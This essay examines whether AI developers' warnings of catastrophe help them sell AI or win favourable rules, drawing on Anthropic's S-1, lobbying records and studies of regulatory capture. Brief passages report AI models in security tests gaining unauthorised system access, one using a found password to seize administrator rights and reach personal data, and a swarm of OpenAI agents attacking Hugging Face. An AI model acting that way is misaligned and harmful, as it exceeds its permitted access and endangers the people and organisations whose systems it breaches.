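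The calculation must also include harm to others. If the first project raised its neighbours' electricity bills by $3 billion, its total value would fall to $9 billion, less than it costs. Developers who say their own technology could cause a catastrophe weaken the case for subsidising faster development, though a serious risk would strengthen the case for paying for safety research and defence.

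The immediate write-off has a separate defence, which York makes by arguing that it removes a penalty on investment. Without it, a company could deduct $100 of wages at once but would normally have to wait to deduct $100 spent on a server. Her argument is strongest when a company buys servers with its own money. A company that borrows can usually deduct the interest too, and the two deductions together can go beyond equal treatment and subsidise the investment. This objection has become more important because AI companies now borrow a lot.

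Bloomberg Government's opinion article *OpenAI's Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism* urges Congress to make any support conditional on measurable public benefits. A tax credit could, for example, require a data centre to pay for its own grid connection or reserve some computing power for universities. Altman has suggested that governments build and own AI infrastructure themselves, according to The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure*. Taxpayers would then receive the profits as well as bear the losses, but they would own chips that might be obsolete within a few years.

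## Do warnings of danger help to sell AI?

In May 2026, OpenAI used a warning to support its case when it asked Congress for public money for "strategic compute". Critics more often say that developers' warnings attract customers and private investors. A warning may convince people that the technology is powerful, or it may distract them from harm AI companies are already doing.

### Danger as a sign of power

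One argument is that warnings of danger help to sell AI by making it sound powerful. Investors have valued AI companies as though they will sell the most powerful technology in history, and a machine that could kill everyone fits that description. "If AI can wipe out civilization," Serazio writes, it can surely deal with a few work emails. Marx (2026) writes in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that stories about rogue AI agents "generate press and impress potential investors".

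Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, argue that the warnings also have a political use. In their account, executives warn of the technology's dangers while asking for capital, subsidised energy and looser environmental rules so that they can build AI before China does. This argument describes how the warnings work and does not measure their effect.

In Jacobin, Richard Seymour explains how fear of AI can help the company that spreads it. The argument is that if dangerous AI is coming anyway, conscientious people should build it before anyone worse does. He traces this reasoning to 2015, when such fears helped to justify founding OpenAI as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had bought. For an investor who accepts the argument, fear is a reason to fund a careful developer.

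The same facts can serve as both a warning and an advertisement. In June 2026 Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that Claude was producing more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase, and that its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that they presented this as a step towards AI that improves itself without people. But software companies reading the post would also learn that Claude might multiply their own engineers' output. The post, published days after Anthropic filed confidentially to go public, suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development. Critics have long called this kind of message "doom marketing", according to Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026).

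Fear of extinction probably deters buyers less than most other fears do. A smoker who quits lowers her own risk of lung cancer, but a company that cancels its Claude subscription does almost nothing to protect its staff from an AI catastrophe. Even a customer who believes the warning therefore has little selfish reason to leave. Shareholders also have little selfish reason to sell, because if AI kills everyone, people who bought Anthropic shares will be no worse off than people who bought government bonds.

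How much a warning can prove depends on which companies issue warnings. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a developer has an exceptional model. If 60 percent of developers with such a model warn of catastrophe, and 30 percent of the others do too, a warning raises her estimate to

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 33 percent

If both groups warn equally often, her estimate stays at 20 percent. Any company can issue a warning, so imitation would soon make warnings useless as a sign of power. Customers can also get better evidence by trying the model themselves.

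### Models too dangerous to release

Customers can't try a model that its developer withholds, so they have to rely more on what the developer tells them. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text fairly convincingly. It published a small version but withheld the largest, fearing that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. Many headlines described an AI too dangerous to release. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. In July, while it was still withholding the full model, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in the company. OpenAI published the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

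The decision brought OpenAI a lot of publicity. It is weaker evidence that fear attracted Microsoft's money, because a company negotiating an investment that large can ask to examine the technology. OpenAI also gave up little by waiting, since it was not yet selling access to its models.

A company forgoes more revenue by withholding a model when customers would pay for it. In 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, through a programme called Glasswing. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in the power, water and healthcare sectors, according to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026).

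A critic could see Glasswing as a sales campaign, since members get used to working with Anthropic while everyone else hears that it has a model too powerful to sell them. But members can check whether Mythos finds real flaws in their own software, which is a test that a vague warning about extinction doesn't allow. Anthropic also predicted that many other companies might have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. That could hurry organisations into joining, but it is an odd prediction to publicise if Anthropic wants to seem uniquely powerful.

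### A foolish sales plan?

The blogger Scott Alexander has answered the critics by saying that frightening people about your own product would be a foolish way to sell it. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy companies typically did the opposite and played down their products' risks.

Anthropic has told investors that its position on AI safety could cost it something. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, quotes its concern about "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Public hostility can also stop construction. Luccioni and LaCroix, who think the industry's alarm has fed a moral panic, list places that have temporarily halted new data centres, among them New York State and Thailand. (Residents often object to the strain on land and electricity, so talk of extinction may have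 had little to do with these decisions.)

Whether the plan is foolish depends on the size of such costs. Suppose the developer in the earlier example is worth $400 billion if its model is exceptional and $100 billion if it isn't. If the warning raises the investor's estimate of the chance that the model is exceptional from 20 to 33 percent, the company's expected value rises from $160 billion to $200 billion. The company gains from the warning unless the resulting rules, protests and lost customers reduce its value by a fifth or more.

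Serazio's own research supports Alexander on one point. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. In the commercials, AI organises book clubs and writes children's fan letters. Companies choose what their commercials say, so if fear sold subscriptions, some would presumably use it. Investors may respond differently from households, so the commercials are stronger evidence against the claim that warnings attract customers than against the claim that they attract investment.

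The website The State of AI applies Alexander's point to investors. It argues that no bank preparing a huge share sale wants headlines quoting the client's own staff on extinction, and that companies spend money to suppress such messages. Despite such headlines, Anthropic's shares sold for more than the company had planned to charge.

### How Anthropic described extinction to investors

Anthropic's S-1 is a useful test, because the company wrote it to sell shares but faced legal liability for misleading claims. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had raised the question of how the lawyers would handle the end of civilisation as a risk factor.

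Anthropic's IPO filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the section at 69,800 words, more than four times as many as Meta's. But Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used 50,400 words, and hardly anyone considers quantum computers a threat to human survival. Investors can sue a company that leaves out an important risk, so lawyers tend to include every risk they can think of. The section's length is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic wanted to frighten anyone.

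Anthropic wrote in its S-1 filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy. It acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Mowshowitz found that Anthropic mentioned the risk only briefly and in the passive voice. He thinks it played down the danger "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company.

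Mowshowitz identifies Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", which means having AI do the research that produces better AI. The company told investors it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve this. Future systems that can improve themselves are also the main worry of Evan Hubinger, one of Anthropic's safety leaders, who considers the risk from current models low.

Anthropic also used milder language in its S-1 than in its public warnings. In September, Dario Amodei said that within 6 to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. In the S-1, Anthropic wrote that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention".

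Anthropic doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover the damage from an AI catastrophe. It also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed system settings and reached an individual's personal information. Break-ins show what a model can do, but unlike extinction, they could harm one particular customer, so a seller who wanted to advertise power through fear would probably have chosen a different example.

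The founders' letter to investors comes closer to what the critics describe. In it, they write that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good", and they present Anthropic as founded largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. Ortutay concludes that enormous risk combined with enormous potential is, in some ways, Anthropic's main selling point. That describes the letter fairly, since it offers investors a powerful technology and a company that will handle it carefully. But if Anthropic had expected fear of extinction to attract money, it would have given extinction more than a brief mention. The S-1 is weaker evidence about Anthropic's earlier publicity, because by October investors had already heard the company's warnings many times.

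### What most companies say about AI risk

Many large companies don't publicly acknowledge any AI risk, which suggests that talk of catastrophe is not a proven way to sell AI. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched the public documents of 200 companies for any acknowledgement of 24 kinds of AI risk. The sample was the world's 100 largest listed companies and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. Of the 100 largest, 32 acknowledged no AI risk, and Saeri and colleagues estimate that the same is true of 62 percent of the largest thousand.

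Thirteen of the 100 largest companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba, develop general-purpose AI. Eleven of the 13 acknowledged that AI can discriminate against people, but only two acknowledged that it can act against human goals or values. None of the 100 acknowledged the risk that developers will race each other at the expense of safety, which experts had rated among the most severe. Across all 24 risks, the experts' severity ratings had no clear relationship to the number of companies that acknowledged each risk.

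Legally binding reports show a similar pattern. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 30,000 annual filings by American companies. The share of companies that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4 percent for 2020 to 43 percent for 2024. The researchers then read the relevant sentences from 50 companies, including the ten largest technology companies, and found mostly legal and competitive worries, such as the cost of complying with new rules or falling behind competitors. They found nothing about dangerous AI capabilities. When the technology companies mentioned harm to society, they often attributed it to other people's misuse of AI.

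Most companies, then, don't boast about catastrophic risk in official documents. Neither study covers Anthropic or OpenAI, because neither had sold shares to the public when the researchers collected their data. Executives may also say more in interviews than their companies put in annual reports. Even so, the pattern is evidence against the idea that warnings of danger generally help to sell AI.

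A reputation for worrying about AI could still help one company because its competitors lack it. Ortutay notes that Anthropic courts business customers by emphasising safety. A bank might well choose Claude because Anthropic seems careful, rather than because its AI seems dangerous.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Warnings of AI danger could help AI companies even if they didn't increase sales, by distracting people from other problems. If worry about extinction draws attention away from biased hiring software, for example, the companies that make and use it may escape criticism and regulation.

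Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this idea in three online experiments with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines that described AI as a catastrophic risk. Others saw headlines about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The researchers compared how worried the groups were about different risks.

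According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, headlines about AI catastrophe made people more afraid of catastrophe but no less concerned about present harm. In every group, people worried more about present problems, such as biased decisions and lost jobs, than about extinction. This is good evidence against the simplest form of the distraction argument, that people who learn about a future danger stop caring about present ones.

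An experiment with headlines can't show what happens in newspapers or legislatures, where time and space are limited. If a parliamentary committee with 20 days for hearings on AI moves five of them from biased hiring to extinction, its members may care about bias as much as before, but they will spend five fewer days on it. An editor who puts Jacob Coxon on the front page has to leave another story off it. Reading a few headlines in a survey is also very different from following years of coverage.

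Swoboda and colleagues look at how politicians and companies have behaved and find the distraction argument largely unsupported. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one focused on catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job losses. Swoboda and colleagues cite earlier research that found that Google searches about AI ethics and present harms had held steady or grown, and that organisations working on AI ethics were still receiving funding.

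They also doubt that companies steer the public's attention towards the distant future. When Gemini produced historically inaccurate images of people, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, publicly called the results "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. In 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from telling regulators about safety risks. If the complaint is accurate, OpenAI suppressed some warnings of danger while spreading others.

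These examples show that concern about extinction did not displace every other concern, but not whether legislators would have done more about bias and privacy if nobody had mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, a developer that spends money removing prejudiced material from its training data might do little to prevent an AI system from escaping control.

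A single rule can also address both concerns. If a law requires developers to test models and report accidents, regulators may learn about both discrimination and dangerous behaviour from the reports. So whether extinction warnings distract a legislature depends partly on which rules it considers.

### How investors priced the risks of using AI

Investors seem to react to some AI risks. Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, studied the share prices of American companies around 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. They judged how well each company managed social risks by its existing ESG score, a rating of its environmental, social and governance record. They also calculated each share's abnormal return, the part of its gain or loss that the wider market's movement does not explain.

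Over about two weeks, the lowest-scoring fifth of companies lost 2.9 percent by this measure, while the highest-scoring fifth gained about 1.0 percent. For two companies worth $10 billion each, that is a difference of about $390 million. The link between scores and returns was stronger among companies more exposed to AI, and ratings for privacy and data security mattered most.

In the options market, insurance against a very large fall in the share price became relatively more expensive for companies that managed social risks badly. Financial analysts did not change their profit forecasts in the same pattern. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors feared rare disasters, such as a huge data breach, rather than lower profits in an ordinary year. Low-scoring companies again did worse in November 2023, when OpenAI's board suddenly dismissed Sam Altman, which drew attention to disputes over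 safety.

Over 2023 and 2024 the pattern reversed. Among companies with high exposure to AI, a portfolio that bet on the lowest-scoring companies and against the highest-scoring ones returned around 55 percent. Ceccarelli and Wang interpret this as the reward for holding riskier shares. It could also mean that investors overreacted in 2022 and later corrected their mistake.

None of this shows how warnings affect a developer, because the study excluded technology companies. People might conclude from a dangerous model that its developer has remarkable technology, but a hospital gets no such credit when its AI system leaks patients' records. The study's risks also included data breaches, which harm the company responsible and its customers, whereas extinction would harm everyone. The release of ChatGPT was a product launch, not a warning, so it also showed investors how useful AI could be.

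### A study that would measure the effect

None of these researchers measured whether a warning of extinction raises a developer's sales or valuation. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, economists could compare its share price with those of other AI companies on days when Anthropic's leaders issue unexpected warnings. They would have to leave out announcements like the June 2026 post, which combined a warning with news about what Claude could do.

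Even then, a share price might be too noisy to show whether warnings raise it. Suppose Anthropic's shares typically move 4 percent a day relative to other AI shares, for reasons unrelated to warnings. Averaged over n separate warnings, the typical error is 4/√n percent. Detecting an effect of 1 percent requires an error of about 0.5 percent, which takes 64 warnings. At the price in Anthropic's share sale, 1 percent of the company is worth about $15 billion. A warning could therefore be very profitable without economists being able to detect its effect.

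For a more precise test, researchers could recruit 3,000 people who choose software for their employers and ask them to spend a real budget on one of two unnamed models with the same price and similar test results. A randomly chosen half would also read a warning from one model's developer that its future systems could cause human extinction. If 50 percent of the buyers who didn't see the warning chose that developer's model, compared with 56 percent of those who did, the difference would be about three times what chance typically produces.

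The researchers should also ask every buyer how capable each model seems. Serazio's explanation would gain support if the warning raised both sales and the buyers' estimates of capability. If it raised only sales, the reason might be that buyers trust a developer that admits to a danger. To test that, another group could read an ordinary warning that the model sometimes makes mistakes.

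## Do warnings of danger win AI companies favourable rules?

A warning that attracts no customers can still benefit a company if it leads to a law that hurts its competitors. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation because they can use it to their advantage. He pointed out that the board controlling American airline routes had not allowed any new major airline into the market since the board's creation in 1938. Economists call this regulatory capture, meaning that rules or regulators come to favour the industry they govern.

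Stigler's explanation was that a few companies gain a lot from such a rule, while each customer loses very little. If a rule lets five companies together collect an extra $1 a year from each of 100 million customers, the companies gain an average of $20 million each and can afford lobbyists, while a customer has little reason to spend an afternoon fighting the rule to save $1.

In 1983 another economist, Bruce Yandle, explained why the public may support a rule like this. His example was a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists wanted the ban for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted it because it closed the legal shops for a day. The two groups never had to meet, and politicians could quote the Baptists in public while taking the bootleggers' money.

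The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, applies Yandle's theory to AI. It casts AI safety campaigners as the Baptists and established developers as the bootleggers. It accepts that many campaigners are sincere and that companies may share their worries, but expects the resulting rules to burden small firms most. It would rather leave safety to insurers and voluntary standards. Developers who dislike regulation would benefit from this approach, so they could be the bootleggers behind R Street's own proposal.

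A Sunday ban on alcohol sales can benefit bootleggers and still be a good rule, since it may reduce drunkenness. For this reason, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts industry influence as capture only if it produces a policy that harms the public interest. By that definition, a company that profits from a law it lobbied for is not necessarily an example of capture.

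### When a fixed cost favours large companies

The usual regulatory capture argument about AI concerns the cost of obeying a law. Writing a safety plan and testing a model can cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one.

| Developer's yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.02 percent |
| $500 million | 2 percent |
| $50 million | 20 percent |

The largest AI companies could easily afford to comply with a new regulation, but the same cost could ruin the smallest. Legislators can prevent this by exempting small companies. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and California's SB 53 put their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. This leaves a company with $50 million in revenue better off than a giant competitor, which still has to pay to comply.

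A company just above the threshold still pays a share of its revenue 100 times as large as the $50 billion company does. If it keeps a fifth of extra revenue as profit, it needs $50 million more in sales to recover the cost, so it may prefer to stay below the threshold. But few companies train frontier models on revenue of that size, and those that do already spend far more than $10 million on computing. One economist whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said the idea of regulatory barriers "just simply doesn't apply" to training runs that cost a billion dollars.

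### What an exemption leaves in place

A law can also help a company by requiring what it already does. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want their existing practices written into law so that competitors have to match them. If Anthropic already tests its models thoroughly, a testing law adds little to its costs but may add a lot to those of an equally large competitor that has been careless. Exempting small companies doesn't remove this advantage. Making careless companies test their models may also be what the public wants from the law.

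In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) proposed regulating frontier models like aeroplanes, with compulsory tests and a power to block or reverse a release. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and run it themselves. Anthropic can withdraw Claude from its own servers, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A law requiring every release to be reversible would therefore ban open-weight frontier models, however rich the developer.

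California's legislators faced this difficulty in 2024 with an earlier bill, SB 1047, and changed its shutdown requirement to cover only copies of a model under the developer's control. Free downloadable models limit what Anthropic and OpenAI can charge, so both companies could profit from a ban on them. A ban might still be right if such a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

Amodei also thinks the most powerful systems may soon resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aeroplanes. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* quotes this remark and accuses him of raising fears that conveniently crush his competition. The accusation fits rules based on this comparison better than it fits the laws passed so far. Governments don't exempt small companies from their rules on plutonium, so legislators who accepted the comparison would have little reason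 to keep the $500 million threshold. Only a few companies might then get permission to build such systems, and Anthropic would probably be one of them.

Limits on chip exports also hurt Chinese competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists three bills on chips and chip exports that Amodei supports. Here a warning about AI controlled by authoritarian governments supports a rule with an obvious commercial benefit for Anthropic.

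### What the companies asked legislators to do

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. A month later Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 to keep general-purpose models such as GPT-3 out of the AI Act's strict "high-risk" category. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI.

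OpenAI was not the only company to ask for less regulation in private than in public. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that publicly support regulating general-purpose AI are much less supportive in private. Companies' positions on bills are therefore better evidence of what they want than their speeches are.

| Proposal | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Opposed it and preferred federal rules | Asked for a weaker bill, then gave cautious support |
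| California's SB 53, passed in 2025 | Asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead | Endorsed it |
| New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 | Supported the final version but wanted a national law | Supported it |
| Government power to block a release | Altman proposed licences in 2023 and opposed prior approval in 2025 | Amodei proposed it in June 2026 |

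SB 1047 would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm, but only for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Google and Meta also opposed the bill, though it should have appealed to a large company that wanted strict rules to keep out competitors. Elon Musk, who owned a competing developer, supported it.

Anthropic asked California legislators to remove a new regulator from an AI bill and to limit the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After they changed the bill, Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added, "we are not certain of this." The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, calls this waffling. Anthropic's conduct is hard to reconcile with a plan to use fear to obtain strict laws, because when a strict bill was before the legislature, the company tried to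 weaken it.

Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless work and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. He says the company helped to pass California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. These laws cost Anthropic very little. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, about eight minutes of the company's current revenue.

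### Sacks's accusation

David Sacks made the best-known accusation of regulatory capture in October 2025, while he was still at the White House. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had published an essay about his fear of the systems he was helping to build. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups.

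Amodei answered a week later. He pointed out that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue. He said harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers. He also said Anthropic would prefer a single national standard, but Congress was moving too slowly.

The exemption is a good answer to the claim about start-ups, but not to the objection about open-weight models, and a company can sell to start-ups while opposing the few that compete with it. Even so, Sacks exaggerated Anthropic's influence. R Street counts more than 1,500 AI-related bills introduced in state legislatures within a year, far too many for one company to have caused.

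Anthropic's later proposals fit his theory poorly. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" in most areas, and that complying with it should not shield a company from liability. A company that wanted to capture its regulator would normally ask Congress for nearly the opposite, a mild national law that would override stricter state laws and protect it from lawsuits as long as it complied. Anthropic gives up nothing by supporting Amodei's position in an essay, so its lobbyists' work on an actual federal bill would be a better test.

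Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of other people it affects. Its directors can therefore defend supporting a law that reduces profits, but this legal form doesn't oblige them to support any particular law.

### Where the political money went

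At the start of the 2026 campaign, most of the AI industry's political money went to opponents of strict rules. If AI companies generally believed that strict rules would protect them, they should have been funding politicians who want such rules.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the main backers of Leading the Future, a political group that wants light national AI rules instead of separate state laws. The group said it raised $125 million in 2025. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections, according to The New York Times.

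In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards on AI. That is just over a tenth of the $190 million that Meta and Leading the Future had between them. These are early figures, and some of Leading the Future's money came from investors who don't run AI companies. In June Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's proposals on testing models and on job losses.

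This imbalance suggests that most of the industry expects to lose from strict rules, but one company could still gain from them. Anthropic's donation would make sense if its leaders believed their warnings, and also if they thought the resulting laws would hurt Meta more than Anthropic.

### The arguments that help industry most

Researchers who study regulatory capture have mostly found companies trying to weaken rules. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 groups or individuals with expertise in AI policy. None worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. Most worried that industry would obtain weak rules or none. Only three mentioned that companies might use regulation against competitors, and two of them doubted that this would happen.

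One of the doubters reasoned that developers were not yet making enough money from their products to care about protecting a market. That reason is much weaker now that Anthropic and OpenAI have together taken in $27 billion in a single quarter, the third of 2026. The interviews are better evidence about how companies influence policy. In 15 of them, experts mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions politicians discuss. For example, companies told politicians that regulation would make America lose an "arms race" with China.

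Agenda-setting could include warnings of extinction, so the high count alone doesn't show that industry relies on reassurance. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for signs of capture in news coverage. They drew up a list of 27 patterns, such as lobbying and hiring former officials, and found 249 instances in 100 articles. The articles were published between 2023 and 2025, around the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The most common patterns included attempts to control the story that officials hear, above all the claim that "regulation stifles innovation" and complaints about red tape. Reports of companies evading laws, or interpreting them in disputed ways, were also common.

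The British summit in November 2023 was about the dangers of the most advanced AI, so warnings of catastrophe had a fair chance of appearing in this sample. The result is therefore useful evidence against the idea that fear is the industry's main political tool. But the researchers counted 249 instances in journalists' reports, not captured laws, and journalists notice a public speech more easily than a private request. One of the researchers cautioned that the study can't show that attempts at capture caused citizens to lose influence, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*.

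In the European Union, a promise of innovation has led to proposals that would loosen the rules for AI companies. *AI Hype and the Capture of EU AI Regulation* (Ruschemeier, 2026) describes a package of changes that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. One would let companies use sensitive personal data, such as health records, to develop AI systems. Another would postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until the end of 2027, and until 2028 in some cases.

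Ruschemeier, a law professor, blames the delay on an "innovation narrative", in which AI means progress and regulation prevents it. She also thinks governments depend too heavily on companies for technical knowledge, because few universities can afford comparable research. She accepts that geopolitics and changing political majorities contributed. The delay also happened because the private bodies responsible for writing the technical standards missed their August 2025 deadline. Even so, a year without these duties is probably worth more to most AI companies than anything in New York's disclosure law.

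### A proposal to slow everyone down

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that critics immediately alleged regulatory capture. They also asked why the companies needed the government's help to stop something they could stop on their own.

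Amodei published his own plan in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He proposed three steps:

1. Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier developer, with access like an employee's, and report on its safety practices.
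2. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, China above all.

Anthropic promised to take only the first step on its own. Amodei wanted governments to require other developers to take that step too, and said the second step would need government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.

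Antitrust law causes much of that difficulty. Suppose two developers each take in $30 billion a year and spend $20 billion trying to overtake each other. If both agree to spend only $10 billion, and neither loses customers, each company's profit doubles from $10 billion to $20 billion, but customers wait longer for better models. Antitrust law exists partly to prevent such agreements between competitors. A writer in Lawfare who wants clearer legal protection for cooperation on safety says a coordinated pause raises this problem most sharply.

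An agreed slowdown could make AI safer and developers richer. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If the law slowed every developer's efforts to automate AI research, Anthropic would also have less reason to fear losing that race, a risk it had described to investors.

But a slowdown could hurt Anthropic too. Investors value its shares on the expectation of years of fast growth, which better models are supposed to bring. If the rules applied only to the leading companies, competitors a few months behind could use the time to catch up.

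The political scientist Dave Karpf thinks Amodei believes what he writes but puts his commercial ambitions first. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that all three steps benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. He notes that Altman and Musk both responded favourably to the plan.

Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf objects that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines, whereas Anthropic can send its evaluators away. He also asks who would pay the evaluators, given that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If they earn a fifth of that for similar work, he expects them to apply for jobs at the company they are judging.

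This is a serious weakness in a voluntary scheme, but a law could correct much of it by giving evaluators public funding and legal powers. Karpf gives Amodei too little credit for asking governments to make the evaluators compulsory. He has a stronger case when he says that Anthropic shouldn't write the law.

The S-1 filing showed that Anthropic had promised little slowing down. After reading it, Mowshowitz concluded that the company would accept the embedded evaluators but would not pace its own development unless the rest of the industry did the same. Anthropic went slightly further a month later, when Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that outside evaluators had started work. He also proposed a law with five elements, including independent audits and a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI.

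Under its own version of the speed limit, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Parekh reports that Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and that its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. Investors may have thought the delay would cost little, or that a future law would hold back Anthropic's competitors. One morning's trading can't show which, but it gives no sign that they saw the plan as a large sacrifice.

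### What the warnings have cost

Anthropic's worst political trouble came from a dispute over how the Defence Department could use Claude. Anthropic refused to allow every lawful use, because that could include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The department then labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". By June the department had moved at least two thirds of its AI work to other companies' models, according to Fortune (2026).

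The courts have disagreed about the label. In August a federal district court ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the label, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Nolan reports that the company told investors the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however it ends, and could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

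Anthropic's dispute with the department followed from its safety policies rather than from its warnings about extinction. The company could have issued the same warnings and accepted the department's terms, or refused the terms without ever mentioning extinction. But officials such as Sacks already resented the warnings, and that resentment may have made a compromise harder to reach.

Anthropic's S-1 connects its views on safety to political danger more directly. It warns that the company could be "disproportionately or selectively targeted" by governments because of its positions, according to Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026), which quotes an Axios report. Axios added that Anthropic had no plans to change its behaviour. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better*, thinks the company is right to worry.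 The warning describes only possible future harm, but it shows that Anthropic did not present its safety positions to investors as a reliable way to win political favour.

In October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios, and Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models.

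The FTC's questions concern what the companies' systems did and whether the companies treated customers honestly. A developer that had never mentioned extinction could face the same questions after a serious incident, so this scrutiny came mainly from the companies' conduct. Warnings may still make it worse, because if executives say publicly that a product is dangerous, investigators can ask why the company sold it and what it told its customers.

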